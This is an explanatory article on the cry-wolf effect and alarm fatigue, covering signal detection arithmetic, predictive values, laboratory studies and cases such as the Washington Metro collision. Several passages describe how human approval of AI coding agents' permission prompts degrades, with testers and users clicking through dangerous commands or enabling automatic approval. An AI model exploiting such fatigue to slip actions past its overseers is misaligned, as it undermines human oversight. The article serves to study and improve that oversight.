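# Cry-Wolf Effects and Alarm Fatigue in Alerts about Automation Reliability

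## Alerts in which a machine reports its own limits

An alert about automation reliability is a signal from an automated system to the person overseeing it that the system may be about to fail or that its latest output may be wrong. For instance, a self-steering car chimes when it can no longer detect the lane markings, and the driver has to take the wheel. Most of these alerts prove unneeded, and people who receive many unneeded alerts tend to respond late, respond without reading them, or stop responding. This loss of response is called the cry-wolf effect when it comes from experience of false alerts, and alarm fatigue when it comes from the number of alerts and the load they impose.

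In what engineers call supervisory control, a person gives a machine instructions, the machine carries them out by itself, and the person, or supervisor, watches the results and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline crews work this way with the autopilot on, as do chemical plant operators and, more recently, software developers whose AI programs write and run code. No supervisor can look at every dial at once, so the job depends on signals that show where to look.

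### Alarms about the world and alerts about the machine

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) quotes a standard definition of an alarm as an audible or visible sign of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a response". This covers both alarms about a hazard and alarms about the device that detects it, which are worth distinguishing. A household smoke detector gives both kinds. Its siren means there is smoke in the room, and its low-battery chirp means the detector may not sound the next time there is.

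The siren is a hazard alarm, a signal about the state of the world. Other examples are the tone that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen drops and the ground proximity warning in a cockpit, which Häkkinen (2010), in *Why Alarms Fail*, classes among the critical alarms of necessity. The chirp is a simple low-confidence alert, a signal that the machine's own output or control may be unreliable. More elaborate versions are now common. An automated car gives a takeover request when the driver has to resume control. A classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, can pass a case to a human reader when its score is too close to the dividing line. An AI agent, a program that uses tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks, can stop and ask its user a question before continuing.

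AI agents stop for different reasons. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, sometimes pauses to ask a question when the user's wishes are unclear. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of the company's usage data, reports that it does so more often than people interrupt it. Claude Code can also show a permission prompt, which asks for approval before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which a prompt came up before the agent ran commands or modified files. Only the clarifying question depends on anything like an estimate of uncertainty. The permission prompt depends on the kind of action and appears even when the action is well founded. It still works as a crude low-confidence alert, because its purpose is to have a person check output that may be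 wrong.

The two kinds of signal also require different work from the supervisor. After a hazard alarm, the supervisor deals with the hazard while the machine keeps doing its job. A low-confidence alert may require the supervisor to check that job or take it over, often without having followed it closely until then.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Any alarm has four possible outcomes, since there either is or isn't a failure and the alarm either sounds or doesn't.

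| | A failure is present | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, treat the most basic alarm systems as classifiers of exactly this sort, with one output for normal and one for critical. Such a device is a binary alarm. Technical limits and noisy data mean that no binary alarm is perfect, and two proportions describe how imperfect it is. The hit rate is the share of real failures that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of trouble-free cases that trigger one. (It is easy to misread this as the share of alerts that are false, a different quantity, which depends heavily on how rare failures are.)

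Signal detection theory, which comes from psychophysics, explains why the hit rate and false-alarm rate rise and fall together. Suppose the machine combines all its evidence into one number, which is higher when trouble is more likely. Over many trouble-free cases, these numbers form a bell-shaped distribution. Over many failures, they form a second distribution, higher on the scale, that overlaps the first. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations, so it measures how well the alarm separates failures from trouble-free cases. The system gives an alert when the number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. It doesn't change d′, which only better sensors or software can increase.

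Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, simulated two alarms for a quality-control task in which 80 students sorted faulty products from good ones. Half the products were faulty. The better alarm (d′ = 2.6) caught 90% of the faulty products and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. The poorer alarm (d′ = 1.05) caught 70% of the faulty products and wrongly flagged 30% of the good ones.

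Suppose a designer wants an alarm to catch 99% of faults. The formula for d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. If d′ stays fixed and the hit rate is 99%, the better alarm has a false-alarm rate of about 40%. The poorer alarm has a false-alarm rate of about 90%, so it would go off in nearly every case.

### The fail-safe approach

Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to what engineers call the fail-safe approach, which aims to minimize missed events. The threshold is usually set so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm, and most of these alarms turn out to be false. Herdt and colleagues likewise find that alarm systems across domains produce too many false positives because people want to avoid the consequences of a false negative.

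A low alarm threshold is reasonable because missing an engine fire is far worse than taking a few seconds of a pilot's attention, and it would be clearly right if nothing else mattered. But an alarm doesn't fix a failure until the supervisor responds. If false alarms make that response slower or less likely, part of the benefit of detecting more failures is lost. Wiczorek and Meyer note that people working with an alarm often distinguish failures from normal operation less well than the alarm would on its own.

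A permission prompt for every command takes the fail-safe approach about as far as it can go, because the threshold is so low that no evidence of trouble is needed. Anthropic, writing about trustworthy agents, describes a trade-off between halting at every small doubt, which leaves the user little benefit from delegating the work, and never halting, which risks doing something the user did not want.

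Many of these prompts are, strictly, nuisance alarms rather than false alarms. Herdt and colleagues define a false alarm as one where the event did not happen, and a nuisance alarm as one where the information has no value to the operator. A prompt before a routine test run is correct by its own rule, since the agent is about to run a command, but the user only needs to click. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

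### Distrust, overload and failure to see the danger

When a supervisor fails to act on a true alert, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The cry-wolf effect is learned distrust. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, people who have repeatedly had false alarms begin to mistrust the system, then respond more slowly or ignore later alarms altogether. Cazares, in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes how some air cargo screeners and systems that look for improvised bombs do well in testing, then alarm so often without a real threat that their operators lose faith, ignore them or even switch them off. Even a detector that goes off only once a month could produce this distrust if it is wrong every time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, one participant expressed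 distrust with hardly any burden, describing the alerts in the hospital's electronic records as so ineffective that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

Unlike the cry-wolf effect, alarm fatigue can set in without a single false alert if there are too many alerts to read. On the Washington Metro, for example, the alerts concerned the automation itself. Its train control located trains by track circuits, which are electrical circuits through the rails that show whether a section of track is occupied. Software in the control centre raised an alarm that a circuit had failed when its readings made no sense, such as when a section showed as occupied with no train next to it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted about 5,000 such alarms a week for circuits that wrongly showed a train and about 3,000 for circuits that wrongly showed none. Together,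 that is about one alarm every 75 seconds, day and night. About 100 of roughly 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

The track readings were false, but the alarms that flagged them may well have been correct, although IEEE Spectrum called the alarms false in its account of the findings. A correct alarm would still be a nuisance alarm for a controller who could do nothing about a flickering circuit. The transit authority classed the alarms as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that a controller had left alone for 60 seconds. On 22 June 2009 the system lost detection of a train standing near Fort Totten station, and the train behind ran into it. The NTSB recorded nine deaths. Investigators concluded that, given the design of the display and the number of routine failure alarms, nobody could have expected the controllers to know that a collision was coming.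 The Washington Times (2010) wrote of thousands of alarm signals that employees regularly "ignored", a word that suggests they had a choice.

Distrust and overload are hard to separate in practice because a low alert threshold causes both. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few attempts. It used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York to compare overload with desensitisation, the idea that people respond less to an alert merely because they have seen it before. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. It fell by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within the year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.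 Newly introduced reminders did not generally become less effective over time either. Of the six that the team could follow, only a flu-vaccine reminder showed an early peak and then a drop, which has an obvious seasonal explanation.

The 30% figure looks like an effect of overload. The figure for repeats is more ambiguous, because the team used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, which resemble false alarms. A doctor who dismisses a repeat may be overloaded or may have learned that repeats are worthless, and it is impossible to tell which from the records. The study was also observational, so clinicians with more reminders per visit may have differed in other ways. Timing may help distinguish overload from learned distrust. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, based on interviews with intensive-care nurses, found that overload came and went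 with the patients' condition and the unit's staffing. Learned distrust presumably would not vary in this way.

The remaining explanation, apart from distrust and overload, is that the supervisor reads the alert but does not see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of AI agents and users' files, found approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, yet a user who approves it authorises whatever code is inside. These prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80, some of which are also among the 31, and some users had turned it on because of overload, to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person "can independently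 see into the loop". Slowing the prompts down would not help a user who cannot tell what the command does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Participants described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

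An experiment by Anthropic shows how easily alarm fatigue can be confused with other causes of ignored warnings. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the low initial rate is harder to explain that way because testers had seen few prompts by then. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may not have read the prompt, out of a habit formed before the test. They also knew they were in a test environment where a careless approval would do them no harm, so developers working on their own code could well refuse more often. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was preparing to make an automated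 check the default in place of these prompts.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the research concerns hazard alarms, or laboratory tasks that stand in for them. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, using alarms that indicated something about the product in a quality-control task, not about the alarm's own condition. Students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment used a similar aid. Ancker and colleagues studied reminders about patients, Cazares wrote about threats, and the hospital literature is overwhelmingly about vital signs. One review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies that examined alerting, all of them about hazard alarms, and 30 reported mainly negative effects.

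There is less direct evidence on low-confidence alerts, and it is more recent. The Metro accident is a single case. The work on AI agents consists largely of interviews, incident reports and usage data, with a few experiments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that earlier research on permission prompts was mostly done outside software development. Two of the distinctions made above also appear in that research, which found separately that displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

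Hazard-alarm findings about thresholds carry over to alerts about a machine's own limits, because the same arithmetic holds for any signal that uses a cutoff to separate two distributions, whether it is a smoke alarm or a takeover request. Findings about human responses are less certain to transfer. A crew that receives a cockpit icing alert may have no other data to consult, as Manzey and colleagues note, whereas a developer can usually open the script behind a prompt, though this takes some minutes. A false hazard alarm discredits only the alarm. A false low-confidence alert could discredit the alert or the machine that gave it, or could even be taken as welcome caution, and experiments on smoke and faulty products were not designed to distinguish these outcomes.

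## Why most low-confidence alerts prove unneeded

A low-confidence alert is harder to check than a smoke alarm because it concerns a failure that may not have happened yet. To tell whether the alert was false, people must know whether the machine would have failed without intervention, and intervening often removes the evidence.

### The missing evidence

Suppose an automated car issues a takeover request on a wet road at dusk, and the driver takes the wheel and gets round the next bend without trouble. If the driver hadn't taken over, the car might have drifted out of its lane, or it might have picked up the lane markings again two seconds later. Whether the request was needed depends on which of these would have happened. The driver doesn't know, and the record of the trip shows only a person steering round a bend.

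To the driver, a request that prevented a crash looks much like a request that interrupted a perfectly capable car. Either way, the driver took over and nothing happened. Drivers who judge alerts by what follows would therefore tend to count too many of them as false, which could feed the cry-wolf effect even if every request were justified. (This is an inference from how the task works, not an experimental finding.)

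Some alerts leave more evidence than others of whether they were needed. When a classifier passes a doubtful case to a human reader, its own answer is already on file, so anyone can compare it with the reader's verdict and count how many referrals were needed. A permission prompt from an AI agent leaves evidence only if the user approves, because the command then runs and its effects may show whether there was anything to worry about. A takeover request from an automated car leaves the least evidence. Engineers could keep the driving software running in the background and compare its intended steering with the driver's, but the comparison loses its value within seconds as the two paths diverge.

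The earlier an alert comes, the more likely it is to be unneeded. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis by Jones on collision warnings, describes a trade-off between giving drivers more time and alerting them unnecessarily. The sensors may have reported a hazard that isn't there, or a real hazard may stop being a threat before the car reaches it. Better sensors would help only with the first problem. The same applies to a car that has to predict its own failure ten seconds ahead, since the faded lane markings may well end after five seconds.

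### Unneeded alerts that people understand

Even when everyone agrees that an alert was unneeded, the reason matters. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, separates false alarms from nuisance alarms much as Herdt and colleagues do. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, go further and sort alarms by three yes-or-no properties: whether the designers intended an alarm in that situation, whether the driver can make sense of it, and whether it is useful. That gives eight types, four of which are not useful. The examples below apply those four to takeover requests.

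| Type in Lees and Lee | Designers intended it | Driver can see the cause | Example of an unneeded takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | The lane markings fade, then reappear |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | The car's position estimate becomes less precise on a clear, empty road |
| Inadvertent or nuisance | No | Yes | A strip of fresh tar throws off the lane detection |
| False | No | No | A random sensor fault triggers the request |

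The labels can mislead because researchers define "nuisance alarm" differently. Herdt and colleagues use it for an alarm that is correct but of no value to the person who gets it, which matches the "unnecessary" and "unappreciated" rows. Lees and Lee use it only for alarms that the designers never meant to give.

Researchers compared unnecessary alarms with false alarms in a simulator study of 64 drivers. The counterfactual problem disappears in the laboratory because the experimenters write the script and know which alarms the driver needed. Each drive lasted about 27 minutes and contained 17 events. In 12 of them another vehicle did something that looked risky but required no action, such as drifting into the driver's lane and moving back. In the other five the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a collision. One group had no warning system, and a second was warned only of the five dangerous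 events. A third group got the same five warnings plus an alarm at each of the 12 harmless events. A fourth got the five needed alarms plus 12 that sounded 100 metres before or after a harmless event, so that they seemed random.

In both the third and fourth groups, 5 of the 17 alarms were needed, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, was 29%. The drivers nevertheless reacted quite differently, braking at 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 among drivers who had received unnecessary alarms, 3.3 among those with the accurate system and 2.5 among those who had received random alarms.

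The braking figures exaggerate the effect of the alarm itself, because each unnecessary alarm came with a vehicle to brake for, and drivers with no alarm also braked at those vehicles, though less often. The dangerous events are a better test, since every group with a warning system received the same alarm. In four of the five, drivers accustomed to unnecessary alarms braked more often than anyone else, including drivers whose system had never given an unneeded alarm. Drivers accustomed to random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. In the fifth, where a parked car suddenly pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly. Among drivers doing a word-search task on a touch-screen, those with any warning system, even the random one, reacted to the dangerous events sooner than those without one.

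So an unneeded alert can leave trust in the system mostly intact if the person can see what triggered it. However, the experiment covered less than half an hour of driving, and Lees and Lee list annoyance as a likely result of frequent unnecessary alarms. It also concerned road hazards. Low-confidence alerts may reduce trust more, because the supervisor often cannot see why the machine is uncertain. A driver can see a car drifting across the line but not a falling score inside the lane-detection software. An alert that worked exactly as designed could then seem as random as a sensor fault.

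### Why calibrated confidence does not help

Even a perfectly calibrated machine gives mostly unneeded alerts under an ordinary alert rule. A machine is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its record, so that, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.8.

Suppose the machine gives an alert whenever its confidence falls below 0.8, and its average confidence in the flagged cases is 0.65. Because the machine is calibrated, about 650 of every 1,000 alerts would concern correct answers, and a supervisor who checked them all would find errors in only 350. Better calibration would not change this, since the machine is already perfectly calibrated.

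In general, the PPV of such an alert is one minus the average confidence of the cases it flags. More than half of the alerts will be true only if that average is under 0.5. A classifier that picks the likelier of two categories cannot meet this condition, because its confidence never falls below 0.5. If it is calibrated and its alerts depend on confidence alone, at least half of them will be unneeded on average, wherever the designer puts the cutoff.

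The problem is that an alarm with only two states can't convey a probability. Each alert is correct if it means that the answer has a 35% chance of being wrong, but if it means that the answer is wrong, it is false 65% of the time. A supervisor can't tell from a plain chime which meaning is intended.

Miscalibration can make alerts more credible. If a machine is overconfident, the cases it rates at 0.65 go wrong more than 35% of the time, so more of its alerts are true. But the cases it rates above 0.8 also go wrong more often than their ratings imply, and these trigger no alert. Even calibrated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones. If a machine gets 99% of cases right and gives every case a confidence of 0.99, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify the 1% that will fail.

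### How rare failures make most alerts false

Many low-confidence alerts are far less credible than the 35% in this example, because designers who want to catch nearly every failure have to flag cases in which the machine is almost certainly right. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explain in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system, with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, can produce alarms that are unlikely to signal a real collision.

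The calculation needs three quantities: the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate b, which is how often the failure occurs among all cases. True alerts come from the failures, so they make up H × b of all cases. False alarms come from the trouble-free cases, so they make up F × (1 − b). The PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts:

PPV = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong, follows in the same way from the correct rejections and the misses:

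NPV = ((1 − F) × (1 − b)) / ((1 − F) × (1 − b) + (1 − H) × b)

Suppose a machine fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and its alert has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a million cases, the alert catches 950 of the 1,000 failures. It also gives a false alarm in 2% of the 999,000 trouble-free cases, or 19,980. The supervisor gets 20,930 alerts, of which 950 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 4.5%, or one true alert in 22.

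The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, still with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the alerts would be true. That happens when hits and false alarms are equally common, so F = H × b / (1 − b).

| Base rate of failure | True alerts per million cases | False alarms per million cases | PPV | False-alarm rate needed for a PPV of one half |
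|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% | 0.0095% |

At 1 failure in 1,000, reaching a PPV of one half with the same 95% hit rate would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.1%, a 21-fold reduction. The alert's sensitivity (d′) would have to rise from about 3.7 to about 4.75, and 3.7 is already well above the 2.6 of the better alarm in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. Raising the threshold would also bring the PPV to one half, but the hit rate would fall to about 69%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) likewise point out that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

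In the worked example, 99.995% of the cases without an alert did not need one. Even a device that never gave an alert would have a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.9%.

These formulas need a count of cases, which is awkward for a machine that checks itself continuously. A car that evaluates its own performance ten times a second makes 36,000 evaluations an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per evaluation and independent errors, the driver would get three or four false takeover requests an hour. In practice errors come in runs, so there would be fewer requests. For systems that watch for threats continuously, Cazares recommends reporting how often false alarms occur instead of the share of harmless cases that trigger them. Lees and Lee cite a field test that measured collision warnings similarly, by distance driven. Over 49,000 miles, 66 drivers got about one warning per 100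 miles, and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles.

### What the developer measures and what the supervisor sees

A developer can truthfully report a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the supervisor can truthfully report that the alerts are nearly always wrong. Cazares calls these the developer's view and the operator's view. Her example is an imaginary air cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 explosives and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items, so only about 15% of its alarms are true.

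Tests can hide the problem when failures are much more common in them than in normal operation. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment were faulty, so 90% of the better alarm's alerts were true. If only 1 product in 1,000 had been faulty, fewer than 1% of the same alarm's alerts would have been true.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, used this effect to create five alarm conditions from one device. Their 56 participants checked containers in a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 80%, which produced PPVs from 10% to 90%. After 100 practice containers, participants' PPV estimates were fairly close to the real values, although they guessed too high at 10% and too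 low at 70% and 90%.

People can evidently learn how credible an alert is, but these participants heard a sound after every wrong response. A driver who takes over after a request gets no such feedback. Manzey and colleagues note that operators may learn PPV and NPV more or less accurately through experience, but do not see the underlying hit and false-alarm rates. How quickly people respond to alerts of a given PPV, and how many they ignore, has to be measured experimentally.

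### More reliable machines and less credible alerts

If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, so that it fails in 1 of 10,000 cases instead of 1 of 1,000, and leave the alert as it was, the PPV falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. The supervisor now has to go through about 211 alerts to find a true one. Failures drop by 90% but alerts by only 4%, because nearly all the alerts came from trouble-free cases. The supervisor therefore has good reason to think the warnings have got worse, even though the machine has improved.

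The assumption that the alert stays the same is a strong one. If the alert uses calibrated confidence with a fixed cutoff, the machine's confidence rises as its performance improves, and fewer cases fall below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, the machine will be wrong in at least 20% of the flagged cases, however rare failures become. But the alert then misses a larger share of the failures. Under the two bell-shaped distributions of signal detection theory and a d′ of 3.7, an alert at a confidence below 0.8 catches about 64% of failures when they occur in 1 of 1,000 cases, and only about 40% when they occur in 1 of 10,000. In the worked example, the alert caught 95% of failures, but the machine was right in more than 95% of the cases it flagged. As failures get rarer, it becomes harder for a designer to keep the alerts credible and still catch nearly all the failures.

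Operators also affect how often warnings are needed. Good operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so the same warning system generally has a lower predictive value when a better operator uses it. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, showed this mathematically for binary warnings and demonstrated it in an experiment with a process control task. They argue that one therefore cannot assign a fixed predictive value to a warning system in a process that people control.

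Suppose two plant operators have identical alarms, each with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The first lets the process drift, and something goes wrong in 1 of 100 periods. The second corrects small deviations early, which cuts this to 1 of 1,000. By the formula, about a third of the first operator's alarms are true, but fewer than 5% of the second operator's are. If the second operator answers alarms more slowly, an inspector might attribute this to complacency, even though the operator's own skill has made the alarms less informative.

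Something similar probably happens with low-confidence alerts. A driver who takes the wheel before roadworks, without waiting for an alert, leaves the car to drive the easy stretches. Most of the remaining alerts then come on stretches the car would have handled.

### The same arithmetic in computer security

The effect is most extreme where a machine examines huge numbers of events for very few real problems. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated this effect for software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when estimating its probability. In Axelsson's opening example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being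 ill.

His model was a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. That gives a base rate of 20 relevant records in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

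The hit rate has little effect on PPV. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, software that catches 70% of intrusions has a PPV of 58%, against 67% for software that catches all of them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software much more than misses do. He expected the problem to worsen, since faster computers would produce more log data while attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

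Axelsson makes clear that the numbers are assumptions, but later data point the same way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks. Only about 0.01% of daily alerts there were linked to a true attack. Many of the rest may have been nuisance alarms, such as a correct flag on an unusual login by an employee who was travelling, but the analysts would still have had to deal with them.

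A low base rate is the main reason most alerts prove unneeded, so one remedy is to raise the base rate that the person faces. Cazares proposes putting two detectors in series. In her cargo example, the first scanner flags 590 of 10,100 items, and 90 of those 590 contain explosives. Only the flagged items go to a second, more expensive scanner, so 15% of the items it scans contain explosives, up from 1% at the first scanner. The second scanner flags 88 of the 90 explosives and only 25 harmless items, which raises the PPV from 15% to 78%.

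These figures are invented, and they assume the second scanner is good at recognising the first one's mistakes. If both scanners reacted to the same harmless objects, the improvement would be much smaller. The second scanner also lets through two explosives that the first one flagged, and a person who sees only the final alarms would never find out about them.

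## The cry-wolf effect in laboratory experiments

Researchers who write about the cry-wolf effect often cite *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He claimed that a false alarm makes a warning less credible, so people react less to the next one, and he called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. His participants were waiting for a shock. In one version of the experiment, they received three successive warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began.

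Breznitz measured fear and protective behaviour separately, since a false alarm might weaken one more than the other. He thought the link between them might depend on when people decided to act, so in a further experiment he used the instructions to control how long they had to decide. Similarly, an operator supervising automation may stop believing an alarm but keep answering it because the rules require it, or may believe it but be too busy to answer.

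A supervisor also has other work, and answering an alert takes time away from it. To reproduce this, later experiments gave participants another task to do at the same time.

### How fast and how often people respond

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people respond to warnings with different positive predictive values (PPVs). Participants also did a background tracking task, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and rapid responses to the warnings. Response times were short at high PPVs and mostly long at low ones. At middle-to-low PPVs they fell into a fast cluster and a slow cluster, so an average for that range would describe few actual responses.

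According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and slow ones at 0.25, the lowest value in the experiment, where only one warning in four was true. Getty and colleagues judged this behaviour "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they had set, although they called the experiment preliminary.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, looked at how often people respond to alarms rather than how quickly. According to *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, 138 students alternated between two computer tasks while alarms went off. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true, and their urgency was low, medium or high.

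About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true (probability matching). The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or to none (extreme responding). Alarm urgency and the difficulty of the other task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Probability matching makes poor use of what a person knows about an alarm's reliability, although it looks sensible. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to 75% of them without being able to tell which are which. That person correctly responds to 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of all alarms and correctly ignores another 0.25 × 0.25 = 6%, so 62.5% of the decisions are right. Responding to every alarm would make 75% of them right. In general, the proportion of correct decisions under matching is PPV² + (1 − PPV)². This is lower than the better of always responding and never responding, except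 when the PPV is 0.5, where every strategy is right half the time, or when it is 0 or 1.

The students may have had some reason for their mixed responses. If they answered urgent alarms more often than others, they were not choosing at random, and an urgent alarm may be worth answering at a lower PPV. But urgency had only a modest effect, so it probably explains only a small part of the matching.

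### One alarm at five levels of credibility

The most detailed laboratory evidence comes from four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 56, 80, 60 and 60 participants. All four used the simulated chemical plant from the Wiczorek and Manzey study described earlier. A red light indicated a faulty container, and participants had five seconds to click "rework" or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to keep ordering chemicals. For each order, they subtracted the amount in stock from the amount needed and typed in the difference.

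The alarm was also the same (hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 40%), and five separate groups again worked with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each miss or unnecessary rework. They also gained 1.5 points for each correct order. The points determined a bonus that could more than double the basic payment of €7.

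In the experiment without cross-checks, participants could base their decisions only on the light. This experiment is not independent of the study by Wiczorek and Manzey, because the two almost certainly had the same participants. Both papers report 27 women and 29 men with a mean age of 26.98. The later paper adds an analysis of each participant's behavior.

On average, the response rate rose with the PPV, much as probability matching would predict. In the second of two 13-minute blocks, participants responded to about 16% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to nearly all at 0.7 and 0.9. But the averages concealed very different strategies. The table counts a participant as extreme if he or she ignored, or responded to, at least 90% of the alarms in that block. (The sizes of the subgroups in the paper's statistical tests imply the split among the three lowest rows of PPV.)

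| PPV of the alarm | Participants | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed | Responded to nearly all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Altogether, 35 of the 56 participants used an extreme strategy, far more than the 10% in the study by Bliss and colleagues. One possible reason is that Manzey and colleagues told their participants, after a practice block, exactly how many alarms would be true. Another is that all the alarms in their experiment were equally urgent.

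Even the participants who mixed their responses rarely matched the PPV. They always responded more often than matching would predict, to 20% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. The difference at 0.3 was not statistically significant, but a comparison of only five people could hardly have detected one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm and chose a compromise.

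Ignoring alarms left more time for the other task. Participants whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less completed more orders than those with more credible alarms.

### When people can check an alarm

Many supervisors can check other data before they respond. In their next experiment, with 80 new students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that opened an image of the heat distribution in the container. The image always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. A cross-check took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not work on the orders.

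The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, participants most often responded to an alarm by cross-checking. In the groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, only two people ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored 90%. At a PPV of 0.9, participants responded directly to most alarms, but only four or five of the 16 did so for nearly all of them.

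Participants made the most accurate decisions when the most alarms were false. They judged 98% of alarms correctly at a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where they trusted the alarm more and checked less.

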